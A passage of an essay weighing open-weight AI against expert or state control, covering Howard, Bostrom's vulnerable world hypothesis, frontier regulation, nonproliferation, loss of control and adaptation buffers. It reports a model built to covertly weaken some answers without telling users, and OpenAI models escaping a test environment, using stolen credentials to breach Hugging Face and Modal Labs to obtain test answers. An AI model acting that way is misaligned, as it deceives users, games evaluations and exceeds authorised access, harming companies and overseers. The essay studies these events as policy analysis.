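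AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) rejects that compromise. The article argues that if the best models become necessary for ordinary work, small businesses and public agencies will have to "rent their digital plows" from a few companies. It points out that developers had already shared more than 160,000 adapted versions of Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Companies that build a product on a model are also better placed than its developer to know what that product needs.

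The comparison with software works well for these benefits but less well for safety. A programmer can read source code, find the faulty line and fix it, but a model's weights are billions of numbers, and it is mostly unclear what each one does. Outsiders can still learn a lot by experimenting on the weights, and can publish attacks and defences for others to test.

A more important difference is who suffers from a flaw. A security hole in Apache puts the people running it at risk, so they want it fixed. But someone running a model that can help make a weapon may want exactly that ability and will ignore any safer version. The many people who examine the model can discover the danger but can't remove it from that person's copy. Governments already regulate the transfer of programs made for breaking into computers, as the AI Frontiers article acknowledges. The article accepts such controls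 for tools with no plausible lawful use, but not for general-purpose models.

Howard cites a rule from computer security that a system should not depend on attackers not knowing how it works. The rule is a good argument for letting outsiders inspect the systems that protect power grids or banks, but not for giving everyone the tools to attack them.

### Access for researchers

In June 2026, Anthropic provided a new example of the power Howard had warned about. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that the company had designed the model to weaken its answers to some requests about frontier AI development without telling the user. Anthropic disclosed this only in a paragraph of a 319-page document. It estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After researchers protested, including some who usually side with Anthropic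 on safety, the company apologised and said it would make the limits visible.

According to Willison (2026), Anthropic's reasoning concerned recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps build the next. In a reply that Willison quotes, Howard proposed that the lab with the top-ranked model agree not to use it for frontier AI research, and that everyone else have access to it. Howard argued that this would stop the frontier from advancing and prevent a dangerous imbalance of power. He said that he doesn't want a slowdown himself, and that the rule is for labs that say they do.

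The frontier would still advance under the rule, although Howard says it would stand still "by definition". The leading lab could continue its research with an older model, and a rival could use the best model to build a better one. The rival would then be in the lead and have to stop using its own model for research. The rule would make it harder for one lab to extend its lead, the outcome Howard fears most. Enforcing it would be difficult, because labs have stronger models that they have not released, and outsiders would need to know how good those models are and what the staff do with them.

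In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski draws a broader lesson from the same episode. He accepts that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons, but he objects that Anthropic assumed the decision was its to make. He argues that medicine and aviation became safer because people could openly challenge assumptions and find mistakes, and that AI needs the same process. University researchers can't take part if they have no access to frontier models, even though universities produced many of the ideas behind them.

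He proposes a research commons, a shared institution with frontier-scale computing power, access to the best models, and public and philanthropic money. Its budget would be smaller than those of the largest labs, but he thinks scarcity might lead its researchers to methods that the labs overlook. He compares the proposal to the decisions that kept the internet's basic protocols open, so that anyone could build on them without a company's permission.

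Konwinski says he does not want openness at all costs. His commons could give thousands of independent scientists access to a dangerous model without giving every criminal access too. This would address much of Howard's complaint about who gets to study powerful AI, but much less of his complaint about who gets to own it. Konwinski also doesn't say who would decide which researchers to admit and which results to publish.

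### Whether there is time to wait

In 2023, Howard advised against hurrying. "We have time", he wrote, citing a forecast about artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with broadly human abilities. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) listed ten things that would all have to happen for the technology to arrive by that date, estimated the probability of each given the ones before, and multiplied them. For example, they gave 60% to inventing the necessary algorithms, 16% to running costs below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one person, and 60% to cheap, capable robots. The product of all ten was 0.4%.

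This forecast was never good evidence that dangerous AI was far away, because it covered only AI that does nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less. An AI far more intelligent than people would not have counted if it was expensive. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders themselves noted that running costs are irrelevant to a single catastrophic act, such as designing a virus to wipe people out. Without the requirements for robots and low running costs, their remaining eight figures multiply to about 4%.

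Nobody can check the forecast until 2043, but newer evidence counts against it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts surveyed in April and May 2026 gave a median 80% probability that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, they gave a 25% chance that it would happen by 2039. Together these figures imply roughly a 20% chance by 2039. The survey's definition of AGI was easier to meet than the forecast's, since it left out physical work and allowed costs up to five times those of a human.

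Progress has also been faster than this panel expected. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. By 8 May, an early version of Anthropic's Mythos had already reached 3.1 hours. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median forecast from late 2029 to mid 2028 for AI that an AI company would value above all its human software engineers.

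Sanders has conceded in online comments that he and Allyn-Feuer may have overestimated the chance that a war over Taiwan would derail progress. He has also cited low investment in AI as a sign that AGI was far off, an argument that was more persuasive when a frontier model cost $100 million than it is now.

Howard also argues for waiting because bad rules can be hard to undo. He cites leaded petrol, which companies went on selling for decades because it was profitable. But a legislature can repeal a licensing law, however difficult the politics, whereas nobody can recall a model's published weights. Howard recommends that regulators follow the medical principle of doing no harm, which applies at least as strongly to a developer about to publish a dangerous model.

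### Whether developing a model can do harm

Rules on use alone would be enough if the stages before use were safe. Howard argues that they are, because a model is a mathematical function that only turns numbers into other numbers. It can't cause harm until someone uses it, so developing it "cannot be a harmful activity".

Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI models broke out of a test environment in July 2026. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, later investigated the agents' behaviour in the hacking incident involving Hugging Face. Howard could fairly reply that a model under test is in use, so rules on use should cover tests. But this would bring regulators into the lab before release, which he wanted to avoid. Training often involves use as well. In reinforcement learning, as Sanders describes it, developers repeatedly run a model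 in an environment, collect data on its performance and train it further on the results.

Howard's fear of theft also weakens his own argument. If criminals can easily copy a lab's weights, a lab that trains a dangerous model and guards it badly has put other people at risk before anyone uses the model. His exception for negligent developers could cover this case, but liability would follow only after the harm. His argument works better for models that can't act on other computers and would be of little use to a thief, which was true of most models in 2023.

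### When a few people are enough

Howard accepts that some people would misuse open models, but writes that "most people are not Bad Guys" and that most will use AI to create and protect. Suppose a published model enables ten million people to attempt an attack, and one in a million of them, or ten people, wants to. If defenders have a 90% chance of stopping each attacker, independently of the others, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. If defenders have a 99% chance, it is about 10%.

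The other 9,999,990 people help only if they raise the defenders' success rate. Howard believes they would, because security researchers, biologists and others could all use the full power of AI to work on defences. His argument therefore depends more on how well defence works against a particular kind of attack than on how many people are good. A 10% chance that one attack succeeds may be acceptable if the attack shuts down a company's website, but not if it starts a pandemic.

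Anthropic published a reply to the July letter in which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, presses this point. He calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good and says he has never supported a ban on open weights. But he worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. He rejects the idea that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. The signatories had made a more cautious claim than the one he rejects, writing that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety.

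Alexander, who is neutral on open weights and doubts they can last, gives a better reason than Howard's for not restricting them yet. Most bioterrorists have been incompetent, and the median non-state attack on Wikipedia's list killed no one. He expects AI to make such people twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so a small AI-assisted attack would alarm governments into acting before a large one. He admits that attacks are so rare, and AI progress so fast, that there might be no small attack first. A ban after the first attack would also not remove the copies people had already downloaded, so the small attack would have to happen before anyone published a model capable of the large one.

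The AI Frontiers article suggests that governments could, if necessary, require outside evaluations before developers release frontier models, including open ones, and have developers share the findings with government institutes. This could reveal dangers before an attack occurs. Amodei also wants mandatory testing for both open and closed models. They differ on the burden of proof. The article would permit powerful open models by default and restrict one only on strong evidence that it poses an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce. Amodei would not assume that open release is either safe or dangerous.

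## The case for control by experts or the state

Howard's case for open access depends on defenders keeping up with attackers. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that they might fail to, because a future discovery could make mass destruction so easy, or so tempting, that today's governments could not prevent it. The paper is about technology in general and mentions AI only occasionally, but much of the case for controlling powerful AI has the same structure.

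### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn, with no way to put them back. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom attributes the fact that humanity has not yet drawn one to luck, since people have not been especially careful about what they invent.

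Bostrom's main example is a thought experiment he calls "easy nukes". A nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom imagines that Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had instead found that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. To persuade other physicists to keep quiet, Szilard would have had to tell them why, which would have spread the secret. If the government had closed the physics departments, some of the excluded students would have guessed the reason. If it had confiscated glass and batteries, people would have hidden some. Bostrom expects that extortionists, nihilists and the merely curious would have destroyed many cities. In the version he calls optimistic, society survives under strict surveillance and executes people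 on the spot for owning forbidden materials.

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly how the world is now, and it has three features:

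- **Limited preventive policing.** States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for a small group to do something that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
- **Limited global governance.** States have no reliable way to solve problems that require them to cooperate, especially when their vital security interests are at stake.
- **Diverse motives.** Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

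Bostrom leaves the hypothesis open, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He distinguishes four ways it could be true.

| Type of vulnerability | Bostrom's example | Who causes the disaster | What would help most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | Anyone can make a nuclear bomb | A few people who want mass destruction | Preventive policing in every country |
| Type 2a | Whichever state launches its nuclear weapons first survives | A few powerful states, each afraid of the others | Global governance |
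| Type 2b | Global warming is several times worse than it is | Millions of people who each do a little damage for a small gain | Global governance and ordinary law enforcement |
| Type 0 | A physics experiment unexpectedly destroys the planet | Well-meaning people who have misjudged the risk | More caution before the first attempt |

In a Type 1 case, even a tiny share of malicious people is too many. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would be more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. How many malicious people civilisation can survive also depends on how much damage each attack does. Most cities would probably survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, but civilisation probably would not last long if they could use that year to make a pathogen that kills billions.

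Type 0 cases are a problem for the argument that decisions should be left to experts. In 1954, American scientists calculated that a thermonuclear test called Castle Bravo would yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. Fortunately, some of the same community had been right when they calculated earlier that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere.

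### Policing and global governance

Bostrom considers several less drastic remedies. Stopping all technological development would be close to impossible and would be a catastrophe. Slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones, which he calls differential technological development, can gain time but doesn't solve the problem if defence remains harder than attack. Threatening punishment does not deter people willing to die.

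Bostrom suggests that halving the number of malicious people might cut the risk from Type 1 technologies by only 5% or 10%. This is because nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation with a technology that does not exist yet. Suppose the number required is equally likely to lie between 1 and 10, between 10 and 100, and so on, across six ranges. Halving the number of willing attackers prevents disaster only if the number required lies between the new total and the old one. The chance of that is log₁₀(2)/6, or about 5%. With three ranges, it is about 10%.

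The remaining option is to intercept attackers before they act. Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones. AI analyses the recordings and alerts officers to suspicious behaviour, and the officers can send the police. He calculates that if the system cost $140 per person per year, it would take less than 1% of world output. He chose the Orwellian name to remind readers how governments could use such a system.

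Policing would have to cover every country, because a pandemic could start in a single state that refused to monitor its citizens. Even then, it would do little about a Type 2a vulnerability, where the states themselves are the danger. Bostrom therefore concludes that only strong policing combined with strong global governance would protect civilisation against most black balls.

He says the argument gives a reason for building these powers that is only as strong as the hypothesis is probable, and he does not say whether it outweighs the reasons against. He says it supports only powers that serve to stop acts that almost everyone opposes or to settle disputes that could devastate civilisation. He suggests designing surveillance so that several independent parties must consent before it operates and so that officials see only what they need. He would start with narrower measures, such as background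 checks in some laboratories and having a few closely monitored companies synthesise DNA for everyone else.

Bostrom also warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, let an intolerant majority suppress unpopular beliefs, and make people afraid to say anything unusual. He adds that if a harmful ideology or special interest captured a world government, political progress might end for good, because no rival state would remain to show a better way. Even if a government built a surveillance system for emergencies and left it switched off, a later government could use it to oppress people, a danger Bostrom calls "turnkey totalitarianism". He still thinks waiting for a clear threat could be a mistake, because the system would take years to build and the warning might come only hours or days ahead.

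He concedes that a single superpower that dominated all the others could provide the necessary global governance, even without a legitimate claim to do so. This matters especially for disputes about AI, because his argument shows why somebody might need the power to prevent a catastrophe, but not who should have it.

### Replies to Bostrom

In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Hanson, 2018), the economist Robin Hanson responds to an early version of the paper. He objects that Bostrom looks for new benefits of stronger governance but says almost nothing about its dangers because he considers them well known. Hanson thinks a fair assessment would look for new dangers as well. He also cites the lawyers' warning that bad cases make bad law. Some extreme and unlikely scenarios favour less governance, he argues, and it is very hard to weigh them against those that favour more.

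Hanson also doubts that small groups are becoming more destructive, and had seen no data showing such a trend. He later added a comment from Anders Sandberg, one of Bostrom's co-authors on the unilateralist's curse. Sandberg had compared weapons by a standard index of lethality and found that assault rifles and nuclear weapons were about equally lethal per dollar. The heavier weapons also needed large support teams, and he found no strong trend in the damage small groups could do.

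This is good evidence against the claim that technology has been steadily empowering terrorists, but weaker evidence against Bostrom, whose black ball would be a sudden discovery. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen illustrates how little warning there might be by imagining a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sands made of magnesium grains with a thin protective coating. Carbon dioxide smothers ordinary fires, so the inhabitants have never seen one. But magnesium can burn in carbon dioxide, and once someone understands enough chemistry to produce oxygen and a strong spark, the fire could spread across the sands and consume everything in its path. Centuries of data on fire damage would not have revealed the danger. Nielsen has made only basic checks of the chemistry, but the point doesn't depend on this particular planet.

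Nielsen calls the opposite view the Friendly World Hypothesis. It holds that humanity is extremely unlikely to reach capabilities that make its destruction nearly inevitable, even with today's limited policing and governance. He believed it for most of his life and thinks many technologists still take it for granted. The disagreement is about whether "recipes for ruin", simple and cheap instructions for causing a catastrophe, exist. He adds that the answer depends on more than physics. For instance, whether a new virus causes a pandemic depends on people's existing immunity.

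In *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, Maxwell Tabarrok (2022) argues that even if black balls exist, freedom and fast progress may be the best protection against them, because one invention can make another less dangerous. For example, cheap vaccines or better protective equipment could defeat an engineered virus without any surveillance. If every black ball has such a countermeasure, developing many technologies at once makes it more likely that the countermeasure arrives in time, and faster research shortens the wait when it doesn't.

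Readers of the essay objected that discovering an antidote is very different from deploying it. An attacker may need to use a weapon only once, while a defence may have to work everywhere all the time. Tabarrok answered that by an antidote he meant one cheap enough to counter the threat. If a virus costs $5 per infection, a vaccine might have to cost $1 per dose. That answer makes his claim more precise but harder to satisfy. Doubling the speed of research could cut the time needed to discover a vaccine from ten years to five, but somebody would still have to manufacture billions of doses and persuade people to take them.

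Tabarrok is more persuasive about government. He points out that states caused the events closest to Bostrom's definition of devastation. The Khmer Rouge, for example, killed nearly a fifth of Cambodia's population. A global surveillance state would have to suppress resistance to survive, and would want nuclear weapons and powerful AI for itself. He also argues that restrictions mostly affect people who obey them. A ban on a cheaper way of enriching uranium would stop companies that make fuel for power stations, but North Korea would ignore it. Several readers complained, with some justification given Bostrom's conditions, that Tabarrok treats Bostrom's analysis as a recommendation. But Tabarrok's objection to giving a government such powers does not depend on whether Bostrom recommended them.

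Nielsen looks for a way between the two, asking whether people could design "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect catastrophic threats while guaranteeing at least as much liberty as people have today. He finds it encouraging that most surveillance agencies have had little outside oversight, because it means designers have hardly tried the obvious improvements. He has no finished design, and says people should be extremely hesitant to accept a regime like Bostrom's.

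### Regulating a model before its release

Applied to AI, Bostrom's argument suggests checking a model before anyone publishes it. The white paper that Howard attacked in 2023 makes a more specific case for this. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, identify three problems:

1. **Unexpected capabilities.** Developers train a language model mainly to predict text, and abilities they did not plan can appear along the way. They may not notice a dangerous one before release.
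2. **Unreliable safeguards.** Once many people use a model, its developer cannot dependably prevent all of them from doing harm with it.
3. **Rapid spread.** Dangerous capabilities can quickly reach people who do not apply the original safeguards at all.

Three problems make one another worse: developers may discover a model's dangerous abilities late, copies of the model may spread, and safeguards may not stay effective on every copy. A developer who discovered a dangerous ability late could still withdraw the model if copies had not already spread, and the spread of copies would matter less if safeguards stayed effective on all of them. When all three occur together, rules that apply only after someone misuses a model are likely to come too late.

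Anderljung and colleagues therefore want rules for the whole life of a model, from development to monitoring after release. Government, industry and others would together set safety standards. At a minimum, these would require developers to test for dangerous capabilities, let outside experts examine the model, and reassess it if new information comes to light. Developers would also have to register and report to regulators, and whistleblowers would be protected. An authority would enforce the standards by penalising companies that broke them, or by licensing the release, and potentially the development, of frontier models.

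Under the white paper's proposal, the results of the risk assessment would determine how a developer could release a model, ranging from no restrictions, through release with safeguards, to no release at all. This differs from the impossible guarantee of safety that Howard had argued regulators would have to demand. His worry about how far such powers might extend is better founded. The proposal covers models that *could* have dangerous capabilities, because nobody knows in advance which ones will, and Anderljung and colleagues admit that their definition is not precise enough for a law. They also warn that regulation could go too far and stifle innovation. They thank Howard, among others, for comments.

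In 2023 they thought the models then in use did not yet appear to pose severe risks to public safety. By mid-2026 the US government was acting as though some did, but without the published standards the white paper recommends. Developers therefore faced something close to licensing without knowing what they had to do to qualify. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the government restricted and selectively released frontier models "with few rules or transparency". Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6.

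### Keeping dangerous AI from rogue actors

Other supporters of control draw on the history of nuclear weapons. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, treat advanced AI as a matter of national security. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They expect the major powers to compete and to deter one another by threatening to sabotage any AI project that might give one state dominance. But they think that all states share an interest in keeping dangerous AI from "rogue actors", meaning terrorists and small pariah states. Their nonproliferation policy has three parts:

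- **Compute security.** Governments would track advanced AI chips and prevent smuggling, much as they control uranium. Chips could contain features that reveal their location.
- **Information security.** Developers would protect the weights of the most advanced models from theft and leaks.
- **AI security.** Companies would build in measures to detect and stop malicious use, just as DNA synthesis firms can refuse orders for known pathogens.

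The parts protect against different failures. A group that cannot get chips cannot train a frontier model, but it might steal one. If it cannot steal one, it might sign up as an ordinary customer, and then the company's safeguards have to stop it. Publishing the weights of a model that could help make weapons would make protection against theft useless and defeat most of the company's safeguards. Hendrycks and colleagues list open-weight AI among the things that increase the danger from malicious actors.

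The comparison with uranium fits chips better than models, because chips are physical objects that few companies can make, while anyone can copy a model file. Chip controls work against groups that need thousands of chips to train a model or run it at scale. They do much less against someone who needs only a small model and an ordinary computer. In Bostrom's terms, controlling ingredients works only as long as dangerous AI resembles real nuclear bombs rather than easy nukes.

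Uranium also has few everyday uses, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues want states to adopt AI throughout their economies and armed forces. Their policy has to keep dangerous capabilities from a few people while leaving useful ones available to everyone else. They recognise that this is more than a technical problem. They write that training a model to refuse harmful requests is a well-defined task, but that getting countries to cooperate on nonproliferation and giving companies reasons to prevent misuse are not.

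### Misuse and loss of control

Most of the argument so far concerns misuse, in which a person uses an AI system to do harm. Hendrycks and colleagues treat loss of control as a separate threat, in which an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it. Good intentions among users would prevent misuse but not loss of control.

An incident in July 2026 shows the difference. According to Nolan, two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, broke out of an isolated test environment. They found a previously unknown software flaw that gave them internet access, then used stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face's systems. They were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that the models also hacked a second company, Modal Labs.

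Nobody at OpenAI wanted the intrusion to happen. Restricting public access would not have prevented it, because the prototype had never left the company. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the attack with its own tests. The incident supports stricter control of what developers do inside their labs, but it weakens the case for trusting them to exercise that control themselves.

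Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, make the most extreme case about loss of control in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). It concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. They argue roughly that developers adjust billions of numbers until a model's behaviour looks right, rather than writing its goals into it, and that many different goals could produce the same good behaviour during training. Evolution similarly selected humans for passing on their genes, yet humans invented contraception. A superintelligence with even slightly alien goals would have a use for the energy and materials that people need to live, and would be able to take them. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore think that it would kill everyone, even if a careful company built it.

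One objection is that developers, unlike evolution, can examine a model, notice unwanted behaviour and train it again. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that corrections made while a system is weak may not last once it is strong enough to resist them, and that people would get no second attempt. Popper's method of trial and error does not work in that situation. But their conclusion depends on several uncertain claims, including that training will fail in this way and that nobody will discover the failure in time. Soares himself says experts are divided between those who put the chance of AI destroying civilisation at 2–20% and those who put it above 90%. Even the lower range would be a strong reason for caution.

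Misuse and loss of control call for different restrictions. A company can reduce misuse by vetting its customers and monitoring what they do. Vetting customers achieves little if the danger is the model itself. That danger requires restrictions on how developers train models and use them internally. The number of developers then matters more than the number of users, because the more developers can each decide alone to take a risk, the more likely it is that one of them will (the "unilateralist's curse"). Some measures help with both dangers. Publishing the weights of a weaker model may even reduce the risk of losing control, if it lets more researchers study why models misbehave.

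Loss of control is also closer to Bostrom's Type 2a than to his Type 1. In a note, he gives the example of a race to build superintelligence. Even if every developer wants to be careful, the leader has to choose between launching its system before it is safe and losing its lead to someone who takes greater risks.

### From testing to prohibition

People who favour control disagree widely about how much they want. Dario Amodei took a comparatively moderate position in a statement Anthropic published on 27 July 2026, opposing a ban that some US officials were reportedly considering on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for permanent military superiority or severe repression. He argues that this danger is the same whether or not the government publishes the weights,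 and that the most dangerous model might be one it trains in secret. His second fear is that models will be misused for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or will have serious faults in their own goals or behaviour. He writes that open weights may increase this risk, but that banning legitimate American businesses from using open models would not help, because terrorists are unlikely to be among them.

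Amodei also thinks the United States should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, crack down on smuggling, and act against industrial-scale distillation, which he says can bring China's best models to within a few months of America's. He supports mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, while less capable ones from startups and universities would be exempt. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biology and alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. He says testing would have to be global to be effective, and that China might agree because it also has an interest in preventing AI-made biological weapons.

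The effect of mandatory testing on open models would depend on what developers had to do to pass. If a regulator judged each model together with its safeguards, a closed model with good filters might pass while an equally capable open model failed, because users could remove the open model's safeguards. Amodei's approach would then not ban open weights as a category, but it might still make many of the most capable open models illegal to release. He points to research on safer ways of training open models that could reduce this difference between open and closed models. The statement does not specify what should happen after a model fails a test.

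Testing also works better for some dangers than for others. An evaluator can ask a model for help with a pathogen and have biologists judge the answer. It is much harder to find out how a model will behave once it has more power than it had in the test. A Google DeepMind employee who goes by Xerxes gave this difficulty as the reason for signing *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that appeared the day after Amodei's statement.

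The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Its signatories worry that AI will soon do much of the research that produces better AI, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They say competition prevents any company or country from slowing down alone. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatories from frontier AI companies by 2 August, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, but most of their employees did not sign it. On the day it appeared, about 10% of Anthropic's staff and 3% of OpenAI's had signed, according to an estimate in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Zvi, 2026).

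The letter does not ask anyone to slow down now, which allowed people with quite different views to sign it. Dean Ball of OpenAI wrote that he did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but that failing to plan for one would be negligent. His colleague Micah Carroll thought countries might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban. Soares found the letter too mild. He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, officials would close it immediately. He also called it futile to rely on security measures once AI systems can rapidly improve themselves.

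Others want governments to prevent anyone from building the most dangerous AI systems. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that developers can build it safely and strong public support for doing so. AI Safety Newsletter reported more than 50,000 signatories. Yudkowsky and Soares go further, proposing an international treaty under which inspectors would monitor all large collections of AI chips. They suggest setting the threshold for monitoring as low as eight of the best chips of 2024, and would also ban the publication of research that makes AI more powerful. States would have to be willing to use force to destroy an illegal data centre.

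Since Llama 3.1 405B already needed about eight such chips, a university or small firm could not legally run a larger open-weight model on its own machines without international monitoring, even for harmless work. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this restriction because they expect the alternative to be extinction. Someone who worries mainly about terrorists has much less reason to accept it, since a ban on unmonitored chips would stop thousands of legitimate users for every malicious one.

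Supporters of a slowdown also differ on what the extra time would be for and who should control the pace. Axios reported that after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said companies might have to slow AI development to give society time to "harden" against new capabilities. Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI employee who signed the letter, wanted democratic processes, rather than individual labs, to set the pace. He added that this would require labs to be much more open about what they are doing, because voters and legislators cannot make such decisions without the facts.

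## Two alternatives: stronger defences and public decision-making

Altman's call to harden society and Wolfe's call for democratic control of the pace each point to an alternative to open access and expert control. Hardening society means building resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, whoever causes it. People who prioritise resilience worry less about who has a dangerous model than about how much damage an attacker could do with one. People who prioritise public decision-making would accept either wide or narrow access if the citizens who bear the risk had chosen it.

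### Why a dangerous capability gets harder to contain

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, accepts most of the case for control. She agrees that advanced AI could make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release a new pathogen, that terrorists would try to do so, and that today's defences could not reliably stop them. She rejects only the conclusion that governments must indefinitely prevent such AI from spreading, which she takes to be the nonproliferation policy of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang.

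Her reason is that training the best model of the day keeps getting more expensive, while reaching any fixed level of ability gets cheaper. Suppose a model able to help a novice make a pathogen costs $100 million to train at first, and the cost halves every six months. After three years it would cost about $1.6 million, which thousands of companies could afford, and after five years just under $100,000. A government trying to keep this ability from terrorists would at first need to watch a few companies, but eventually a large part of the population.

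Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium. Inspectors could at first track large stocks and enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch everyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. Real nuclear weapons never became that easy to make. With AI, she writes, something that needed a world-class computing cluster often runs on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later.

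She therefore separates policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed level of capability. Export controls can limit how many organisations build clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips, but they can't prevent someone from running eight in a basement. This makes them useful to a government worried about a race between great powers, but they do little about terrorists, who need only a model good enough for an attack.

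### Adaptation buffers

Toner complains that many advocates of open models stop there, although the danger remains if restriction fails. She proposes preparing during what she calls an adaptation buffer, the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability, when people know what attackers will soon be able to do.

For cyberattacks, Toner suggests training the operators of critical infrastructure, building the best models into widely used defensive software, and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack. For biological attacks, governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, expand disease monitoring and fund vaccines that work against many pathogens. She says she is no expert in either field and offers these ideas only as a sketch. Most of these measures don't need AI, so they don't depend on defenders having better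 models than attackers.

Developers can lengthen a buffer by keeping new models private for a while, which postpones wide availability. Toner supports this modest form of nonproliferation. Forecasters can also start the buffer earlier by recognising a capability sooner, for example through trials that measure how much a model helps people with the steps of making a weapon. When OpenAI reported that its Deep Research system was close to helping novices create known biological threats, Toner concluded that the buffer for that capability had already begun.

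Toner doesn't promise that this will work. Someone might discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, leaving no buffer. If several new dangers arrived within a few years, together with economic and political upheaval, she would not be optimistic about humanity's chances. Above all, her argument doesn't cover loss of control. People have often adapted to tools that made criminals more dangerous, but they have no experience of machines more capable than themselves. A superintelligence that worked against its developers could be dangerous even if nobody published its weights.

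She suspects this explains much of the disagreement. When she questions people who advocate nonproliferation because of terrorism, she finds that many are at least as worried about AI takeover and want a delay of only a year or two. That is close to her own view. Hendrycks and colleagues, however, seem to want lasting restrictions, which require far more surveillance than a delay.

A delay also helps only if defenders use it to fix flaws, and the record since Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 is discouraging. Aspen Digital's *beyond model restrictions* concludes that the new frontier models found software flaws faster and in greater numbers but did not speed up repairs. Suppose AI helps defenders find 1,000 serious flaws a month and they can fix 300. After six months, 4,200 flaws remain open, and attackers who then get a similar model can start finding them too. More time would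 help these defenders only if they also got more people or better tools for repairs.

Waiting also has drawbacks. An article in the online publication Lawfare applies the idea of an adaptation buffer to trusted access and points out that delaying a model also delays its benefits, including lifesaving ones. Outsiders also find it harder to check a developer's claims about a model they can't use. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) raises the political concern that keeping models from bad actors may take up the money and attention that cyber defences need.

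The steps needed to prepare are fairly clear. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* recommends that the US executive branch work with companies to decide which flaws to fix first, and that Congress fund help for local utilities, small businesses and the volunteers who maintain open-source software. Another Lawfare article calls for the government to hire more technical staff and set standard procedures for evaluating open models before the next dangerous capability arrives. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found existing resilience efforts "uneven and largely untested".

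### Many defences instead of one

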